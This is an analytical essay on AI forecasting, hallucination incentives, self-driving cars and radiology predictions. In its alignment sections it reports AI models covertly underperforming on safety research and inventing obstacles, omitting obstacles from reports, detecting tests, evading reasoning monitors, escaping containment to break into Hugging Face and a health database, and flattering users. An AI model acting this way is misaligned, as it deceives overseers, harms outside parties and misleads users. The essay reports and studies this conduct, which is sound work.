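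In November 2025, leading models still guessed at most of the questions they couldn't answer, instead of declining. The rate was 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 81% for GPT-5.1 and 64% for Grok 4, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. With only a few weeks left in the year, Suleyman's prediction had failed on this measure.

The rates a year later were far more varied. Artificial Analysis revised the test, removing questions that had become too easy, and on the new version Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% (*AA-Omniscience v1.1*). On the original version, GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% in September 2026, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its accuracy was 4 points higher (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Claude Opus 5, however, answered more often when unsure than its predecessor did, and its rate rose 14 points to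 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

If "largely eliminated" means a rate below 5% for at least one leading model, Argon reached that threshold by November 2026. The overrun ratio is then about 1.3, or about 2.2 if Suleyman meant the start of 2025. This threshold is generous and was chosen after the fact. A model that declines every question has a rate of zero, and Argon's caution may have reduced its number of right answers. The benchmark also gives a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and Argon was not among the top three. Since it gave so few wrong answers, that ranking implies it got at most about half the questions right.

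OpenAI's own evaluation gives much lower figures for the same models. When the company launched GPT-6 Astra, its announcement first gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but within three hours these had changed to 2% and 9.4%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. Both evaluations show a large improvement from Sol to Astra, but a buyer who wants to know how often Astra makes things up could find either 2% or 51%. The 51%, from Artificial Analysis, is bound to be high because it leaves out every question the model got right.

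### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traced hallucination to two stages of development. In the first stage, a model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling from patterns in the text, but no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday. If the date appears only once in the training data, the model has little basis for telling the true date from a false one. The analysis implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

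Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the tests that developers compete on discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and declining scores 0. Guessing would score better on average even if the chance were only 1%.

Now suppose a wrong answer costs k points. A model with confidence p expects to score

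p − k(1 − p)

and answering pays only if this is above zero, which means p > k/(1 + k).

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering when 30% sure | Answering pays if confidence is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.8 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.0 | 90% |

Test designers can therefore set whatever standard of caution they want, if the instructions state the penalty. The United Nations University's *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts* gives the paper's example of telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because mistakes lose 3 points. It also lists popular benchmarks that give no credit for declining to answer, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which test academic knowledge.

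Which of two models looks better can depend on the scoring rule. Suppose both are sure to answer 60 questions out of 100 correctly and have a 30% chance of being right on each of the other 40. One model always guesses, and the other declines to answer when its confidence is low. The guesser gets about 72 right and 28 wrong, so it beats the other model by 72 to 60 on an ordinary test. If the test deducts a point for each mistake, the guesser loses by 60 to 44.

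On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's small model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. A small version of GPT-5 got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) used this comparison to show that ranking by accuracy favours o4-mini, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

In a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, one of its authors said that later training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. This only partly answers Bender. A model can avoid false statements by staying silent, but customers also want it to be useful. The calculation also assumes that the model knows how confident it should be. If it is 90% sure of answers that are right half the time, a penalty of 3 points won't stop it from giving them.

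The diagnosis was public for months before OpenAI's scores on AA-Omniscience improved. The company's own researchers had already explained the incentive and proposed a remedy when GPT-5.6 Sol came out in 2026 with a rate of 92%. The remedy may have been harder to apply than to describe. Or OpenAI may have been able to make its models more cautious but prioritised other things, in which case the demand argument failed even though a solution was available.

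### Whether customers want an assistant that declines

A company might have good commercial reasons to leave its models overconfident. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued soon after the paper appeared that users would quickly abandon a chatbot that said "I don't know" to 30% of their questions. They would notice every refusal at once but discover many false answers late or never.

The AA-Omniscience scores illustrate the choice with real models. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and its hallucination rate implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Over 100 questions, Fable would give roughly nine more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Fable is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a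 right answer does good. That may well be true for someone looking for film recommendations, but it is certainly false for a pharmacist checking a dose.

The objection is reasonable for casual use, but customers differ, and refusal isn't the only alternative to bluffing. An assistant can also look the answer up, or give its best guess and say it is unsure, and a customer who is told "probably 1987, but check" has lost very little.

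Some customers, such as lawyers, penalise errors heavily. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a benchmark from Harvey, which makes software for law firms. On the benchmark's main measure, a single invented citation or other serious factual mistake reduces the score for a piece of legal work to zero, however good the rest is. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra passed at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The pass rate also depends on legal skill, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap comes from fewer fabrications. But OpenAI put the result in its launch announcement and sells a version of the model for lawyers, which suggests that companies can earn money from accuracy where mistakes are expensive and someone checks for them.

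### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

User approval can also make a model worse. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, for instance by praising a bad business plan. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it flattering them absurdly and endorsing harmful decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

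OpenAI explained that it had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the new signal had weakened the main one, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the results of the standard tests and of a trial with a small number of users looked good. The company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

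If OpenAI had looked only at what users preferred in the trial, it would have kept the update. It reversed the decision within days because of complaints and bad publicity, which is a point in favour of the market. But the flattery was so extreme that people joked about it, and a milder version might have earned the same good ratings without the complaints. Some people also grew attached to GPT-4o's warmth. When OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 that August, customers protested, and the company brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

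### The case that markets will supply alignment

Some people extend the demand argument to alignment, which means getting AI to do what its developers and users intend. A business won't pay for an agent that deletes its files or ignores its instructions, so AI companies that want customers must build models that behave. If this is right, alignment needs no special effort from governments or charities, because it is part of making a good product.

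AI companies advertise alignment. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called its September model the world's "most intelligent and aligned model" and reported that in one test it went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large reduction in a fault that customers would notice and hate.

OpenAI has also given up a product launch over alignment. On 28 September 2026, it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", or in how it reported its work to users, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose its actions. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, which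 was a bad time to have no new model. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* describes the decision as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

It is hard to tell how much commercial pressure contributed to this decision. Since July, two OpenAI models had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and another had accessed an Australian health database. The company had reason to fear lawsuits and regulators as well as lost sales, and its safety staff presumably cared about the problem for its own sake. The episode shows that a company under commercial pressure can refuse to release a model, but not that the pressure caused the refusal.

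### Faults that customers don't see

Customers can only reward behaviour they can observe. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Customers notice an unfinished task immediately, but discovering that a finished report leaves out information the model had takes much more work.

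Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a fault of that kind. The new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra and did about as well on most alignment tests. But in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI explains in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions. Anyone who uses the model without those instructions is more exposed to the omissions and may not know that they occur.

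The company's safety report, parts of which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, adds that the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings make good test results less reassuring, partly because a model that detects a test may behave differently outside it.

A stranger fault turned up in GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI had advertised as the most aligned. Researchers at the company noticed that when they gave it safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. They then built pairs of matched coding tasks and described one in each pair as safety work and the other as AI capabilities work. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the safety versions and 16% on the others, according to *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms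 on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI's monitors had not flagged the behaviour as misalignment. Marcus Williams, commenting on the results, said there was no evidence of a deliberate strategy and that the model might find such tasks suspicious but not want to refuse openly. A company that buys Astra to write marketing copy would never encounter this fault.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If so, a company can remove the faults that customers complain about and leave related ones in place. Once the complaints stopped, the company would have much less commercial reason to look for the remaining faults.

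A defender of the market can reply that customers don't have to find faults themselves. Most drivers can't assess a car's brakes, but they can read crash test results, and large businesses can pay specialists to test an AI model before they sign a contract. AI companies also use their own models. OpenAI's researchers found the problem with safety research because it got in the way of their work, so OpenAI didn't need outside pressure to investigate. A company that relies on its models to build their successors has a strong interest in whether those models do the work honestly.

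This reply is convincing for faults that testers know how to look for. It is a weaker answer to the problem that the people harmed by a fault may not be the ones who pay for the model. Hugging Face and Australian patients were harmed, but not as OpenAI's customers. Suppose a fault does $100 of expected harm per customer, with $60 falling on outsiders and $40 on the customer. If customers recognise only half of their own share, they would pay $20 to remove the fault. If the repair costs $50 per customer, a company that considers only sales will leave the fault in, even though the repair is worth twice its cost.

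Liability law could make the company pay for the harm to outsiders, and independent testing could help customers recognise the harm to themselves that they currently miss. Together, these would give the company in this example a reason to spend the $50. But the market would then need a good deal of help from courts and testers to supply alignment, and would supply it only for faults that someone had already found.

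## Self-driving cars and radiology: from demonstration to dependable service

Faults are especially hard to find in a self-driving car, because the worst ones may appear only once in millions of miles. A car can therefore impress its passengers for years before it is safe to remove the driver. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich. In 2012 he rode in a Google prototype that drove onto Highway 101 in California and safely back to the office. Google's project later became Waymo, which began offering the public rides with nobody in the driver's seat in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. It opened the service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024, 12 years after Brooks's ride.

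Nobody doubted the demand for self-driving cars. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and a taxi company that didn't have to pay drivers could undercut its rivals. Carmakers and technology companies spent heavily, and by 2012 they had prototypes that worked on ordinary roads. The argument from demand failed at the later step, because companies didn't turn these prototypes into a dependable product by the promised date.

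### How many miles show that a car is safe

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher.

Let F be the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the car is no worse than people, we need n to be so large that a car exactly as dangerous as people would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

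(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

People driving about 275 million miles would be involved in about three deaths on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Extending the same formula to allow for deaths raises the requirement to about 435 million miles if one occurs and about 578 million if two do. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars.

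A large commercial fleet collects the evidence much faster. Waymo's cars were driving over four million miles a week by February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), so they would cover 275 million miles in about 69 weeks. By September they had driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). But the benchmark counts every death, whoever is to blame, so it would include crashes like the one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car killed someone by hitting a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The benchmark also includes motorcycles, country roads and bad weather, so it is a poor match for taxis that mostly drive on city streets.

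Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a developer can gather evidence about them much sooner. The same formula gives about four million miles without an injury, a distance Waymo drives in a week. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix was 76% lower than that of human drivers, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* (2026). The institute cautioned that people and companies report crashes under different rules. A gap that large is still good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often, though the evidence about deaths is much weaker.

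### Why each improvement uncovers rarer faults

A demonstration can't reveal rare failures. When companies test self-driving cars in California with a person at the wheel, they have to report each disengagement, when that person takes over because of a technical failure or another concern. In 2025 Waymo's test cars averaged 19,234 miles between disengagements and those of a smaller company, Nuro, averaged 646, according to Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* (2026). At those rates, a journalist on a 20-mile ride would see a flawless drive 99.9% of the time with Waymo and 97% of the time with Nuro. The two would look equally good, although one needed help 30 times as often. (A disengagement is not a crash, and the companies test on different roads, so the figures are only a rough guide to safety.)

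Improvement also gets slower if the amount of testing stays the same. Suppose three kinds of situation cause a car to fail, and its developer drives 100,000 test miles:

| Situation | Failures per million miles | Failures seen in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 1,000 | 100 |
| Uncommon | 100 | 10 |
| Rare | 10 | 1 |

Fixing the common failures cuts the total from 1,110 per million miles to 110, and fixing the uncommon ones cuts it to 10. But engineers had a hundred examples of the common failures to learn from and only one of the rare ones. They must drive a million miles to see ten rare failures, and ten million to see ten failures of a kind ten times rarer. With the same fleet, each tenfold improvement takes ten times as long as the one before. A company can keep up its pace only if it expands its fleet tenfold each time or finds the failures another way, such as in a simulator. A simulator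 is a good substitute only for situations that somebody has thought to simulate.

Andrej Karpathy, who used to run self-driving at Tesla, says that going from 99% to 99.9% reliability takes about as much work as going from 90% to 99%. He calls this the "march of nines".

The situations also become stranger. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), Brooks describes a delivery outside his house on a steep San Francisco street. A nine-foot load stuck out from the back of a lorry, and an empty Waymo coming down the hill tried to squeeze past it. Brooks walked at the car until it backed away. It tried twice more before turning round, apparently after a remote worker redirected it. A human driver would have seen that the lorry would be there for a while. Engineers are unlikely to have planned for this particular delivery, and a city keeps producing such cases.

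### What the companies promised

Executives made many dated promises about self-driving cars. These are some of the best known:

| Year | Promise | Money | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Google's Sergey Brin: ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | $1.1 billion spent by the end of 2015 | Public driverless rides near Phoenix after eight years |
| 2013 | Nissan: commercially viable self-driving in several models by 2020 | Not disclosed | Nissan sold driver assistance that a person must supervise |
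| 2016 | Ford: taxis without steering wheels by 2021 | $1 billion pledged to the start-up Argo AI | Argo closed in 2022 and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion |
| 2016 | Lyft: most of its rides in self-driving cars by 2021 | Not disclosed | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
| 2017 | General Motors: driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | More than $10 billion on its company Cruise | Driverless rides in San Francisco from 2022, and closure in 2024 |
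| 2018 | Waymo: up to 20,000 Jaguars in two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | More than $11 billion raised by 2024 | Nearly 4,000 cars by mid-2026 |
| 2019 | Tesla's Elon Musk: over a million robotaxis in 2020 | Not disclosed | First public rides without a safety monitor in 2026 |

Brin's promise came closest, with an overrun ratio of 1.6. Bloomberg reported a McKinsey estimate that the industry had spent about $100 billion by 2022.

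This table can't give a failure rate, because famous promises tend to be the ones that failed. Brooks's 2017 list of 20 predictions by executives has the same problem, but he has at least kept the list fixed and followed every item. By his count, none of the 18 predictions due by the end of 2025 had come true, even late.

A self-driving car company can lose its business over a single trip, even if its cars handle almost all the others. One accident did much to end Cruise. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her as it tried to pull over. Cruise was not open with regulators about the dragging. General Motors suspended the service within weeks and gave up on it in December 2024.

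### Waymo's service and its human helpers

Waymo added Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in California in September, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. Customers clearly want the service, but the empty miles and the people who support the cars cost money.

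When a Waymo car's software can't decide what to do, it can request help from a remote worker. These workers give advice "but do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", Waymo said in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only a separate team in the United States can move a stopped car. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 a time for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open.

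Robotaxi companies won't disclose how often remote workers step in (Hawkins, 2026, *Robotaxi companies won't say how often remote operators intervene*). Brooks writes that people believe it happens every few miles. Waymo's staffing figures allow a rough check. In February, about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. The cars drive four million miles a week, which is nearly 24,000 miles an hour, or 340 for each worker. If the cars needed help every three miles, each worker would get 113 requests an hour, or one every 32 seconds. So either most requests take very little time or they are rarer than Brooks suggests. In both cases, Waymo has one remote worker on duty for every 43 cars, far fewer than one driver per car.

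But this arrangement works only if the cars don't all need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put traffic lights out across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests arrived together that some cars sat waiting and blocked junctions. Waymo suspended the service in the area. If 1,000 cars each needed 30 seconds of help ten times an hour, they would keep 83 workers busy, more than Waymo had on duty for its entire fleet two months later. Waymo responded by changing the software so the cars would act more decisively in a power cut.

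### Roadworks on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 21 May 2026 it announced that it had suspended them nationwide while it improved how its cars handled roadworks, and it paused its Atlanta service because of trouble with flooded roads, according to Reuters' *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta operations amid safety fixes* (2026). Curry's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (2026) reports that Waymo then recalled the software on nearly 4,000 cars after 13 incidents at construction zones in April and May. One passenger said his car had driven through cones, swerved around huge trucks and sped away from the police.

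Waymo said its cars safely passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day (quoted in SFist, 2026). That would be about 610,000 times in April and May, or 47,000 for each reported incident. At that rate, a test run through 1,000 construction zones would have had only a 2% chance of revealing the problem. The incident rate on freeways must have been higher, because Waymo's figure includes city streets.

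Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, with other cities to follow. On 17 November, California ordered Waymo off its freeways again and called the cars an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the order followed new encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, where Brooks had taken his successful ride 14 years earlier. Two months of updates, simulation and testing had evidently not removed the fault. Waymo's service is dependable on city streets in ordinary conditions, but not yet on every road or in every emergency.

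### Tesla's late start

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car to watch for danger. By June 2026 it had only about 50 cars there, while Waymo had more than 250, according to Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026). Tesla's fleet then grew quickly. Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reports that by 17 November Tesla had registered 1,507 cars for driverless use in Texas and Waymo had registered 1,321. A registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers. About half of Tesla's registered cars were Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. Public Cybercab rides started in Austin in September and in Dallas on 19 November.

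Tesla's cars had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September, about 1% of Waymo's total. At the human rate, we would expect 0.02 deaths in that distance. Even a car ten times as deadly as human drivers would have an 80% chance of killing nobody, so we would learn almost nothing from an absence of deaths.

Musk's bigger promise was that a software update would turn customers' own cars into robotaxis. Tesla now says this may begin in the second quarter of 2027, and only in the areas where its robotaxis already operate, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). Many customers who paid for the feature have cars with older computers that can't support it.

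### Brooks's predictions and how he graded them

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of forecasts in *My Dated Predictions* (2018) and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most have the form "no earlier than" a given year. By his own rule, such a prediction is wrong, and too pessimistic, if the event happens before that year.

Brooks expected no driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points in a major American city before 2032, even in a restricted area. *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) defines "arbitrary" in its table as what Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already do. In January 2025 he conceded that riding with Waymo in San Francisco seemed much like the service he had described, eight years ahead of his date. He still did not mark the prediction wrong, because people in remote centres help the cars and because the cars are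 less flexible than human drivers about where they stop.

The objection about remote help became harder to defend in July 2026. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks decided to count services with remote help when judging another forecast, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. This was generous, since it made that forecast easier to prove wrong. But he left the 2032 prediction open, and remote help shouldn't disqualify Waymo there either.

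Waymo chooses where to pick Brooks up and rarely drops him right at his house. His prediction called the pick-up points "arbitrary" to distinguish an ordinary taxi service from one with marked stops like a bus, and Waymo is far closer to the taxi. On that reading, he was wrong by about eight years. If "arbitrary" means any address at all, the prediction still stands. He also predicted that a more limited service, with fixed stops and restrictions on weather and time of day, would come no earlier than 2021. Waymo beat that date by about three months in the Phoenix suburbs, if a service with remote help counts.

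His forecast that Waymo will not reach 50 cities by the end of 2027 will probably come true, but by a smaller margin than he expected. He assumed that Waymo would end 2026 in ten cities and would then need to grow fivefold in a year. It had already reached 14 by September, so it needs to grow by a factor of 3.6 by the end of 2027.

Brooks has also underestimated Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was not on a path to becoming a real service and that its taxi without a steering wheel was years from any realistic deployment. Eight months later the taxi was carrying members of the public, although on a small scale.

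He has also been too optimistic. He thought a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and now considers this very unlikely. Overall, he was much closer to the truth about self-driving cars than the executives on his list. But a "no earlier than" prediction also counts as correct if the event never happens, so it can show that a forecaster resisted the excitement without showing that they knew when the event would come.

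### Four time scales

Brooks thinks that forecasters go wrong by confusing four processes that run at different speeds. A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years, and sometimes far longer, to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Publicity can build within months. Finished software products usually take 20 years or more to reach widespread use, and hardware takes longer. A technology must then be in large-scale use for over 50 years before it reshapes the economy. Someone who sees headlines about a demonstration every month may expect the product to spread just as quickly.

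One of Brooks's readers objected that these cycles are getting shorter, especially with generative AI. Brooks replied that people in every earlier boom had also believed their time was different. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't answer the objection, because some things do spread faster than before. ChatGPT had about 100 million users within two months, since anyone with a phone or a browser could use it. Brooks's example of slow software is the Unix operating system, which began in 1969 and took decades to become dominant through its descendant Linux. But companies had to rebuild their systems to adopt Linux, whereas a person can try a chatbot in a minute. A business that wants to reorganise its work around a chatbot is closer to the position of those companies.

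Even hardware can be deployed faster than Brooks expects. He admits that he didn't foresee how quickly SpaceX would increase launches of its Falcon 9 rocket, which had launched 46 times after eight years and 582 times after sixteen.

Waymo's fleet grew about 2.6-fold between May 2025 and June 2026, from 1,500 cars to nearly 4,000. If it grew 2.6-fold every year for five more years, it would reach around 475,000 cars. If each car drove as much as Waymo's cars do now, the fleet would do about 1% of American driving. So Brooks could still be right that the service will take decades to change how most people travel, even if he is wrong about when it would arrive.

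### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, similarly drew a conclusion about a profession from a task. "People should stop training radiologists now," he told a conference in Toronto in November 2016. He thought it was completely obvious that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", because it would get much more experience. He added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

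On some narrow tasks, AI beat his deadline by years. In November 2017, researchers at Stanford presented CheXNet, a neural network trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. They compared it with four radiologists on 420 images. On a measure that penalises both missed cases of pneumonia and false alarms, it scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387.

In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained similar networks to detect pneumonia. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals than on X-rays from the hospitals where they were trained. The networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital an image came from. Since pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, a network could score well partly by recognising the hospital instead of the disease.

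Later systems proved useful in ordinary care. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their scans read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with the help of AI, which chose the scans that needed a second reader. In results published in 2025, radiologists using AI detected 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work. This is strong evidence that AI can help radiologists, but it doesn't show how AI would perform alone, because a radiologist still read every scan.

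Hinton was therefore right that deep learning would match or beat radiologists at reading some kinds of image. The ten years he had allowed ended in November 2026, and hospitals were still hiring and training radiologists. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

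Even if AI had become better than radiologists at reading every kind of image, that would not have been enough reason for hospitals to stop training them. One study found that radiologists spent only about 36% of their time interpreting images. They also decide which scans a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors, and carry out procedures such as biopsies. Cheaper and faster reading can also lead doctors to order more scans, which adds to this other work.

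Hinton's point about experience is also weakest for rare diseases, where mistakes are easiest to make. A network can learn from far more ordinary chest X-rays than any doctor will see in a lifetime, but only a few dozen images of a very rare disease may exist. Most commercial tools avoid the problem by checking for one or a few common conditions, which leaves a person to notice everything else.

Following the advice would have done damage that took years to reverse. Becoming a radiologist in the United States takes about five years of training after medical school, so if the programmes had stopped admitting doctors in 2017, the last trainees would have qualified in about 2022. If the programmes had reopened then, no new radiologists would have qualified until 2027.

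## The record of individual predictions

Hinton's prediction about radiologists is a single case. Collections of predictions are a better guide to how well people forecast AI, provided we know who chose them and who graded them.

### Human-level AI in twenty years

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, analysed a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. The dates varied widely, with gaps of fifty years between forecasters, but the waiting times clustered, with 34 of the 95 predictions placing human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away.

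One explanation is that such a date suits a researcher's career, because it is near enough to make the work seem important but far enough away that the researcher may have retired before anyone can check. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death.

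The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but this finding came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016) showed the mistake in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. People have cited the finding as proof that experts know nothing special about when AI will arrive. The spreadsheet had no column for whether someone was an expert. It had a column for how each person had reached their prediction, where "expert authority" roughly meant relying on an expert's intuition without further reasons. Armstrong and Sotala counted the 62 predictions with that label as the experts' and the other 33 as the non-experts'. An AI researcher who backed up a date with a detailed model therefore counted as a non-expert. Rodney Brooks and four other people appeared in both groups.

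Armstrong then produced a new breakdown by occupation:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ a good deal, although some of these percentages come from small samples. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* describes AGI researchers as typically decades more optimistic than other AI researchers. This doesn't show which group is right. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so they may have been optimistic before they became experts.

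Most of these predictions can't be checked yet. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the data, the median year by which forecasters thought AI was more likely than not to arrive is 2037. Forecasters before and after 2000 gave similar waiting times, according to the same page. If people in 1990 and 2010 both said "about twenty years", the second group had either seen little progress or paid little attention to it. But such long-range forecasts are a poor guide to claims about the next one to three years.

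### Predictions about 2025

Jessica Taylor's yearly evaluations focus on near-term claims. Taylor graded twelve predictions about 2025 and found ten false or probably false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI. In the tenth, made in 2023, Taylor doubted that models would be able to handle certain word puzzles that are easy for people, and reasoning models proved this wrong. The only clear success came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, who predicted that no single system would manage more than four of a list of hard tasks.

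Taylor chose the twelve predictions rather than sampling them at random, so the one success among them can't be used to estimate how often AI forecasters are right. Taylor also points out a selection effect, since people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to believe that AI will soon be impressive.

A verdict of "false" also doesn't show how wrong a prediction was. In late 2024, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, so the forecast missed by less than eleven months, if we ignore which company's model did it. The overrun ratio is between about 1.7 and 1.9. Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date, because it needed insight and not just steady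 work. McLau's forecast was false as stated, but it was a much better guide to the timing than a guess of 2050 would have been.

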